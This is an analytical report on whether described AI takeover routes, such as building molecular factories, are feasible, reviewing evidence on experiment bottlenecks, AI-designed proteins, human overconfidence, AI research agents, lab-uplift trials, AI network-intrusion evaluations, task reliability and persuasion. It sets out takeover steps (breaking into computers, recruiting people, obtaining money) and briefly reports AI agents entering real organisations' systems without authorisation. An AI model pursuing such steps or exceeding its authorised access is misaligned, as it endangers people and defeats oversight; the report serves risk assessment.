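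A superintelligence could instead order many designs at once and hope that one works. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, 300 designs would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. But designs that share an assumption aren't independent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a false belief about surfaces would ruin them all, no number of designs can raise the chance of success above 70 per cent. Similarly, according to the 2023 post, even 10,000 attempts in parallel would fail, because the necessary data doesn't exist yet.

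The founder compares the problem to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind his back. Ten thousand brilliant engineers could think about it for a billion years and guess no better. A defender compares it instead to finding out what the sun is made of. Someone in the 1500s might have said this was impossible because nobody could go there and take a sample, but Kirchhoff and Bunsen found out around 1860 from dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight.

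The sun is a better comparison for chemistry than the number of fingers, which leaves no trace to study, because thousands of published measurements contain traces of chemistry. But Kirchhoff and Bunsen could read the lines in the sun's spectrum only because they had heated known elements in a laboratory and looked at the light. They replaced a trip to the sun with an easier experiment. A superintelligence might find many such substitutes, but it would still have to carry out those experiments.

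How much the existing literature reveals about molecular machines is an open question, and the commenters' answers below are guesses. The defender with the sun example wouldn't bet either way at even odds on a superintelligence succeeding without running experiments, but would choose "yes" if forced. Another commenter gave the team of 10,000 engineers about a 40 per cent chance after a billion years of thought, with limited computing and practically no experiments. The founder answered, "absolutely not". The founder also noted that many published results don't hold up when others repeat them, so a machine that only reads would first have to work out which results were reliable.

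### A mind 10,000 times faster

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think both very well and very fast. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of their book's online supplement, they compare transistors with neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while they put the fastest neurons at a hundred signals a second. At one billion switches a second, the transistor is ten million times faster. They suppose that a computer needs a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural signal, in which case it would still be 10,000 times faster than the neuron.

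They call this a lower bound on one aspect of what physics allows, and they don't claim to know how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron. They use the thousand switches to cover the effect of a signal, not how a neuron "decides" to send one, but they would be surprised if that decision needed many more steps in a row. They give a firing rate that some neurons exceed several times over, but the ratio is so large that this makes little difference. The estimate makes it plausible that a digital mind could think thousands of times faster than a person, but it doesn't show whether anyone could afford to run a superintelligence at that speed.

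Thinking faster shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking. If a project takes people a time T, thinking takes up a fraction p of it and a machine thinks s times faster, the new time is

T × (1 − p + p ÷ s).

Suppose a project takes ten years, half of it spent thinking and half spent waiting for equipment, materials and results. If the thinking were 10,000 times faster, it would take about four hours, but the project would still take five years. If thinking took up 90 per cent of the original time, the project would take about a year. At 99 per cent, it would take about five weeks.

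This calculation is too pessimistic about the machine because it assumes that a faster thinker would run the same experiments. While waiting a day for a result, a mind at that speed would have the equivalent of 27 years to reconsider earlier results and plan the next experiment. It would surely waste fewer experiments than a human researcher does. The formula still shows why speed alone isn't enough. Once thinking takes almost no time, the project lasts as long as the remaining experiments do, and making the mind another thousand times faster would barely shorten it.

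### What would limit a million superintelligences

Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, argued about these limits with a reader called kokotajlod in the comments on *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal's history of the nanofactory project. Kokotajlod objected that the difficulties of human scientists were irrelevant, and asked whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology within a few years. He thought they would easily come up with good ideas, but was unsure whether laboratory data or computing power would be the main limit. Titotal thought that it would probably be experiments, at least for an AI that had to work in secret.

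| Claim | kokotajlod | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying factory of diamond-like material is possible in principle | About 80% | 0–10% |
| Some impressive self-copying machine is possible in some material | 95% | Above 95% |
| The world will see a very powerful machine of this kind | About 50% | No figure |

The estimates in the middle row agree less than they appear to, because Kokotajlod and Titotal had different machines in mind. Kokotajlod meant one dramatically more impressive and more programmable than ordinary life, while Titotal meant only something more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and had no idea how much more. Kokotajlod called his 50 per cent a wild guess and gave only 5 per cent to a factory of diamond-like material, because he thought a worse but easier material would probably be used instead. So both doubted that anyone would build the machine the Nanofactory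 Collaboration had in mind.

Titotal and Kokotajlod disagreed most about how fast the laboratory work could go. Titotal argued that the machines would either have to hire people to do the experiments, which would then go at a human pace, or first have people build a specialised automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlod replied that people acting purely on a machine's instructions needn't work at their usual pace, and that an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or perhaps two, to build. But he was assuming an obedient nation of human helpers, and he granted that secrecy would make everything harder.

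Kokotajlod suggested spreading one's uncertainty over many tenfold increases in research effort. For example, one might give a 5 per cent chance to success within the first tenfold increase over what people have done so far, 5 per cent of what remains to the second, and so on. The chance of success after n increases is then

1 − 0.95^n.

Six tenfold increases, a millionfold in all, give a chance of about 26 per cent, and it takes 14 to pass 50 per cent. The 5 per cent was only an illustration, but the method shows what each side has to argue. A million superintelligences could easily supply a million times more thought about molecular machines than people have, but a million times more experiments would be much harder to supply. The Nanofactory Collaboration used less than $4 million worth of time and equipment between 2001 and 2010, and a million times that is nearly $4 trillion.

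The method also supports kokotajlod's position in one respect, because people have put so little effort into this technology that even an ordinary government could easily afford the first few tenfold increases. Titotal's guess that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away assumed the current rate of research, which is very low.

### How often computer designs work

Biologists have now measured how often computer-generated designs work when built. These rates bear directly on the one-shot dispute, because the designers usually can't correct a design before it is tested.

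*One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses AlphaFold 2 to design proteins that bind to a chosen target. Between 10 and 100 per cent of the designs worked, depending on the target, averaging about 46 per cent. Chai Discovery, an American company, reported in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) that about 16 per cent of its designed antibodies bound to their targets, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for earlier computer methods.

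Whole genomes are harder to design. King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, tested about 300 computer-designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen, about one in twenty, produced working viruses. The designs were based on a small, very well-studied natural virus.

| Design | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins that stick to a target (BindCraft) | Designs for 12 targets | 46% on average |
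| Antibodies (Chai Discovery) | Up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets | 16% of designs; half of targets |
| Genomes of bacterial viruses (King and colleagues) | About 300 | 16 genomes (5%) |

These results lend support to Yudkowsky's side. A few years earlier, a laboratory might have screened thousands of candidates to find one protein that bound to its target, and now it may need to test only a handful. If each candidate is cheap to test, a 5 per cent success rate is enough.

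The antibody figures also show that designs for the same target tend to fail together. If every design had an independent 16 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would produce at least one success for about 97 per cent of targets, but Chai Discovery succeeded for only half. Some targets were evidently much harder than others for reasons that affected all or most of the designs, so another 20 of the same kind might not have helped.

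All three projects worked with proteins or DNA, where the programs could learn from enormous archives. Sticking to a target is also one of the simplest things a protein can do. A molecular factory would need many different parts that move and work together, and most have no natural relatives that a program could learn from. The results are good evidence that data can replace many trials in a well-explored field, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in a field nobody has explored.

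### Laboratories run by AI

If an AI can't avoid experiments, it might at least run them itself. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) described an early attempt at this, a robotic laboratory in California called the A-Lab, which mixes and heats powders to make new solid materials. They reported that it made 41 of its 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The robots had done the physical work quickly, but the software had often misread the measurements or taken a known compound for a new one.

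In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger trial, in which the language model GPT-5 planned experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The goal was to lower the cost of making a protein outside living cells, a routine process that researchers had already spent years improving. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 combinations of ingredients and cut the cost to 40 per cent below the best earlier result. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

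That is a useful improvement. Although GPT-5 chose the experiments, it made progress by running a very large number of them and looking at the results, much as the critics would expect. A superintelligence would presumably need far fewer than 36,000, but nobody can say how many fewer, since the trial didn't measure how the number depends on the planner's ability.

The trial also weakens titotal's dilemma, because an AI that can rent time in an existing automated laboratory doesn't have to build one first. In 2023, titotal expected something like this, and listed more automated production, better robots and further research on molecular machines among the developments that would require a fresh look at the argument. At the time, titotal thought the argument would hold for at least several more years.

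However, Ginkgo's robots move small amounts of liquid between plastic plates, which many customers need. No company rents out a robotic laboratory for work like the carbon experiments on silicon, so an AI would have to persuade people to build one.

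## Experiments that compare describing with doing

People have tried to build molecular machines only once, so nobody can tell how the work would have gone with a better plan or a cleverer planner. Experiments are easier to interpret because researchers can ask people what they expect of a plan, have somebody carry it out, and compare the result with what people expected. No experiment has included a superintelligence, but some test the kind of human reader who finds a takeover plan convincing, and others test AI systems that had to turn an idea into a result.

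### How people judge a description

People often think they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, showed this in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices worked, and afterwards rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Their first experiment had only 16 participants, all graduate students, but ratings also fell when they repeated it with undergraduates.

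Adults judge how well they know facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than how well they understand devices. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found a similar pattern in schoolchildren, who overrated their grasp of devices but not of procedures. Readers may therefore judge correctly that they know how to order a parcel, yet overrate their understanding of how a hired technician could produce the first molecular factory, which is a mechanism. They can test that understanding by trying to write down how it would be done.

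Philip Fernbach and three colleagues, whom the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, found the same illusion about government policies. People who had to explain in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it, and their views became more moderate. Listing reasons for their preferences did not have these effects. Debates about takeover contain many reasons and few detailed mechanisms, so they may do little to correct overconfidence. This applies to sceptics too, who may be sure that a route would fail without having worked out how.

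Detail can also make a story seem more probable than it is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied the conjunction fallacy, which Yudkowsky warned about in his 2008 chapter. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, he describes one of their experiments, which involved 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The longer story can't be more probable, because it includes the suspension in the shorter one. Yet the analysts who read the longer story gave it an average probability of 0.47 per cent, compared with 0.14 per cent for the shorter story in the other group.

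One defence of the analysts who read the longer story is that the invasion was a possible cause of a breakdown in relations that the other group may not have thought of. In that case, the other group made the mistake by overlooking it. A takeover route can likewise remind a reader of a possibility she had missed, and she may then reasonably decide that takeover is more likely than she thought. But she should still consider takeover by any means at least as probable as takeover by that route.

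Hints can't explain a simpler experiment, in which the players saw all their options at once. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice turned up anywhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so it could appear only if the shorter one did. The shorter sequence wins about one game in eight and the longer one about one in twelve, but 65 per cent of 125 students bet on the longer one, which looked more like the output of a mostly green die. Later experimenters have reproduced the fallacy many times, although it is much less common when people count cases instead of judging probabilities.

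People also misjudge how long their own plans will take. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Their average prediction for how long they would need if everything went as badly as it could was about 49 days, which was also too short. About three in ten finished by the date they thought most likely. Students showed the same optimism about shorter assignments, but it disappeared when the researchers made them connect their past experience to the current task.

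The early dates for molecular factories fit this pattern, because the people who proposed them were predicting progress in their own field. It is less clear that the planning fallacy affects someone reading another person's takeover plan. When Buehler and colleagues had observers predict how long other people would take, the observers tended to overestimate the time.

These are all errors by the human judging the route. She could make them however capable the machine was, so they can't show that a superintelligence would fail. It might know exactly how well it understands a mechanism and how long the work will take. But people have to decide whether to believe the feasibility premise, and a feeling that the route would work is poor evidence for it.

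### Research ideas before and after somebody tried them

Even a careful reader may be unable to tell from a description whether a plan will work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much experts' opinions of a research idea change once somebody has carried it out. The ideas came from an earlier study and all involved new ways of prompting language models, which means wording or arranging the instructions a model receives. Human experts had written some of the ideas, and an AI agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, had written the rest. Expert reviewers had already rated the written proposals and preferred the AI's.

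Si and colleagues then gave each of 43 experienced researchers one idea at random, without saying who had written it. Nineteen received human ideas and 24 received AI ideas. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
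|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They finished slightly behind the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that difference could easily be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores did.

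Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. The reviewers thought both groups followed their assigned ideas about equally closely and wrote code of similar quality. The researchers did change some details to save time and money, for instance by replacing a planned human evaluation with an automatic one in six of the AI projects. Si and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they left those six out.

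A better explanation is that reviewers of the written proposals often assumed that the method would work and judged everything else. One of them wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could check whether the improvements existed, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that almost no reviewer of the proposals had mentioned. Readers of a takeover plan can just as easily assume that it would work and judge only the rest of it.

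Si and colleagues dropped one project because the researcher's idea was so vague that carrying it out would have meant inventing the method. Most published takeover routes are too vague by the same standard.

The ratings before the experiments were mostly a weak guide to the ratings afterwards. This is important for any planner that thinks of many plans and picks the most promising. Suppose that how promising the plans look and how good they are both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. If the most promising plan is z standard deviations above average in promise, its expected quality is

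r × z

standard deviations above average. For the best-looking of 100 plans, z is about 2.5, and for the best-looking of a million it is about 4.9. With a correlation of 0.2, the winner out of a million plans would be only about one standard deviation better than an ordinary plan. With a correlation of 0.9, the winner out of just 100 would be more than two standard deviations better.

Thinking of more plans therefore helps an agent little if it can't tell which ones are good. A superintelligence would presumably judge plans far better than the reviewers did, but the experiment can't show how much better, especially in a field with little data to judge from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and prompting is a small part of research. The result is more useful as evidence about the experts, who overrated plausible proposals in their own field.

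### AI agents on unpublished research questions

People did all the practical work in that experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave whole projects to AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, search the web and work for days with little supervision. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the data going into a certain kind of model.

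The agents couldn't look up the answers, because the papers were not online. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

The agents did nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had to fix one software bug, and they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite.

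Neither paper was close to good enough: one scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The graders said the agents had chosen their data and experiments badly and had drawn conclusions that didn't follow. In the data project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success, then argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both graders also found the papers very hard to read.

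Both graders said that the agents had started with hypotheses much like the graders' own early ones, so the agents could outline the research about as well as the experts had. The agents went wrong when they had to decide whether an idea had really failed and what to try next. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new approach.

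They also managed their resources badly, although they tended to stop early, unlike Buehler's students. Both spent less than half of the money for the model. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same research mistakes but ran out of money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Twelve of the study's co-authors made predictions before seeing any results. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which was much too pessimistic. The median estimate of the papers' chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent. Even AI researchers had trouble predicting which parts of a project an agent could do.

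Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approaches. The agents had six days, whereas the original researchers had spent months on their papers, but more time would probably not have helped agents that stopped early. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They published their reviews and most of their records so that others could check their interpretation.

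A superintelligence would presumably avoid these mistakes, because judging when a line of research has failed is a cognitive task. But the experiment shows that an agent can produce a sensible outline and complete almost every technical step while the project as a whole still fails, so a good outline doesn't show that the rest will follow.

Newer models had similar trouble with laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real biology projects up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next step, and graded each answer on 20 to 22 criteria drawn from what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. But they interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed.

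That result comes from a company's own test, with one attempt per task. A test graded this way also can't measure ability far above the human level, because an agent that found a better next step than the scientists did would lose points for disagreeing with them.

### Novices in a laboratory

In Yudkowsky's route, a hired person does the first physical work. The closest controlled test of this is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading language models (77 people).

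The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. Working alone, they attempted five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each result.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). That difference is too small to show that the models helped or hindered. People with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of them reached the step.

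When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The combined analysis wasn't part of the original plan. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the main measure, so it doesn't show that the models were useless.

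In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the language-model group would complete the core sequence. In both groups, they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, and they overestimated how much the models would help.

OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had beaten 94 per cent of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account by one of the trial's authors published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a separate study in which novices worked on biology problems entirely on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This study and the trial used different tasks and measures,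 so their figures can't be compared exactly, but language models seem to have helped much more on a computer than in a laboratory.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people without language models became more convinced that one would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

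A later reanalysis weakens the simplest explanation for this result, that the descriptions were good but beginners lacked the manual skill to follow them. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They concentrated on one task in which people had to choose the right materials and method before doing any practical work. In the original count, only 12 of the 56 people with language models who had requested the right materials went on to succeed (about 21 per cent), which made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

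But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and some then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent. Bad advice from the models therefore caused some of the failures, since many participants were following plans that couldn't have worked however skilled they were. The 41 per cent may be too high for novices in general, because those who planned correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

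Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they expect a new trial could show a larger benefit. Nobody seems to have published one yet, so the only randomised trial of this size with novices in a real laboratory is still the one that tested models from mid-2025. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a recent report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT on professional researchers, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

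The trial does not set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could get people to do. A much better adviser would make fewer errors and notice when a beginner had misunderstood. It would ask for photographs when it needed them, whereas four in ten of the participants with language models never uploaded an image. A superintelligence with money could also hire trained technicians, and the novices' low success rates would then be weak evidence about its chances.

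In other ways, the participants had an easier job than the person in Yudkowsky's route. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to hide anything. Experts already knew how to do every task, so detailed, working instructions existed for each one, and a better adviser could have found them in the literature. The person building the first molecular factory would be following instructions that nobody has ever carried out. We can't tell from trials of familiar tasks how often such instructions would work, even if a superintelligence wrote them.

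## Steps of the described routes that AI systems have carried out

The same few steps recur in most of the described takeover routes: the AI breaks into computers, gets people to work for it, obtains money, keeps a long project going and makes something physical. AI systems have now attempted all of these in some form, usually in tests.

A step that an AI system has completed is better evidence than an outline, because it shows that the system can do at least that much. But it shows this only for conditions like those of the test. A model that takes over an unguarded network, for example, has not shown that it can take over a guarded one.

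### Breaking into computers

The evidence is best for computer intrusion, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated company network without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one such network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 consecutive steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours.

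AISI first reported a complete solution in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 and finished the whole chain in three of its ten attempts. The other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only about two more than Opus 4.6.

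In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no earlier model had solved.

These networks were easy targets. AISI told the models to attack and gave them network access at the start. Nobody was defending the networks, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

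AISI then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger protection, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

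| Simulated network | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average 16 of 32 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
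| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in five, but the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be chance. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost only $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier exercises. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on research questions did this badly. An intruder gets much clearer feedback than a researcher, since each attempt to gain access either works or fails.

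Zero Energy had automated protection, but still had no staff to watch for intruders or respond to them. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were off, and AISI had disabled one common protection for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

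Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

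Results on real products are less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that a commercial evaluator set on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again without planting any weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38 per cent, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the hardest level.

Attackers don't always need the hardest level. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has recorded several intrusions since September in which people used autonomous AI tools, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The tools got in through simple weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years, and the attacks disrupted their work. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing also entered the systems of real organisations without authorisation, including those of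 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Running a long project

A takeover would probably need an agent that can keep working towards a goal for weeks or months. METR measures something close to this by giving models tasks that people have also done. It estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to a given level. The most quoted figure uses a 50 per cent success rate.

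METR's original figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, vary greatly with the chosen success rate. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks as short as 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The same comment gives 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes for o3, OpenAI's earlier model. GPT-5 therefore lengthened the 50 per cent figure by about half and the 80 per cent figure by only a quarter.

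This matters for a long plan because every essential step has to work, so the probabilities of success at each step multiply. A system that is right half the time can be very useful to somebody who checks its work and throws away the failures, but that success rate is much less useful to a system carrying out its own plan if a single failure can end it.

METR fits a curve to its results, and the two GPT-5 figures are enough to reconstruct it approximately. The chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is about

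1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ 137)^0.81).

On this curve, GPT-5 would reach 95 per cent reliability only on tasks of about four minutes, and 99 per cent only on tasks of about half a minute. Both figures are extrapolations, and a model may fail a very short task for reasons unrelated to its length. An agent can compensate for low reliability by checking its results and trying again, if it notices the failure and the failure did no lasting damage.

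GPT-5 is now an old model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate. If it is 50 per cent, and the ratio between the task lengths at 50 and 80 per cent success is the same as it was for GPT-5, these models would complete tasks that take a person about seven hours 80 per cent of the time.

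The update also included tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article suggests that models do better on tasks a computer can check because of how they are trained. Developers let them attempt a problem many times and reward success, which works well in programming but less well for a task such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to appear.

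OpenAI's own records show that its agents also fail at many research tasks much shorter than a working week. The company reported in November that they completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success varied widely with the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run a model for users. Researchers at the company said that the main ideas behind its latest models had still come mostly from people.

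Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such records as proof that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. If METR's working week means a 50 per cent success rate on 40-hour tasks, OpenAI's agents do appear to reach that rate only on tasks less than a tenth as long. Naam argues that test designers favour tasks a computer can mark, which leaves out much of what makes real work messy.

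He is probably right about the mess, but the comparison is imperfect. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. If people give better agents harder work, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Even so, the success rates in OpenAI's records at least doubled in about eight months, which suggests that the technology has not stalled.

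*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI abilities. So an agent today can complete some very long technical tasks and still be a poor choice to put in charge of a project. A takeover plan involves plenty of both long technical tasks and project management.

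### Persuading people and earning money

In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that their AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The donations matter because they measure what people did, and people often tell a researcher they agree with something without acting on it. The result makes the early part of Yudkowsky's route, in which a machine persuades or bribes a stranger to help, more believable than it was in 2022.

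But a donor makes one small decision, while a technician working for a secret employer has to keep cooperating for weeks. During that time she can look things up, talk to somebody else or call the police. A persuasion experiment doesn't measure how long she would stay persuaded once she had doubts. Some people do work for frauds for years, so the need for lasting cooperation is an obstacle but doesn't prove that the step would fail.

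The machine would also need money to pay her. The best-documented trial of an AI-run business is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The model lost money, selling some goods below cost and giving discounts when employees talked it into them. In a later phase, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, but people could still talk them into bad deals.

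The shop's customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing it, so they were harder on it than most shoppers would be, but still much gentler than a real opponent. Persuading people and resisting persuasion are different skills, and a takeover would need both. A model that could out-argue a champion debater might still give away its stock to an employee who told it a sad story.

However, a system that runs a shop badly may still be able to steal money by breaking into computers, and some of the described routes need only modest sums. The trial is better evidence of how consistently a 2025 model could look after its own interests than of whether a superintelligence could pay people to work for it.

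### Making physical things

There is much less evidence of AI systems carrying out the physical steps. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, which helped Anthropic set up its shop, had language models control a household robot in an office. The robot had to do the parts of a delivery job, such as finding the right package and noticing when somebody had moved. The best model succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for people controlling the same robot.

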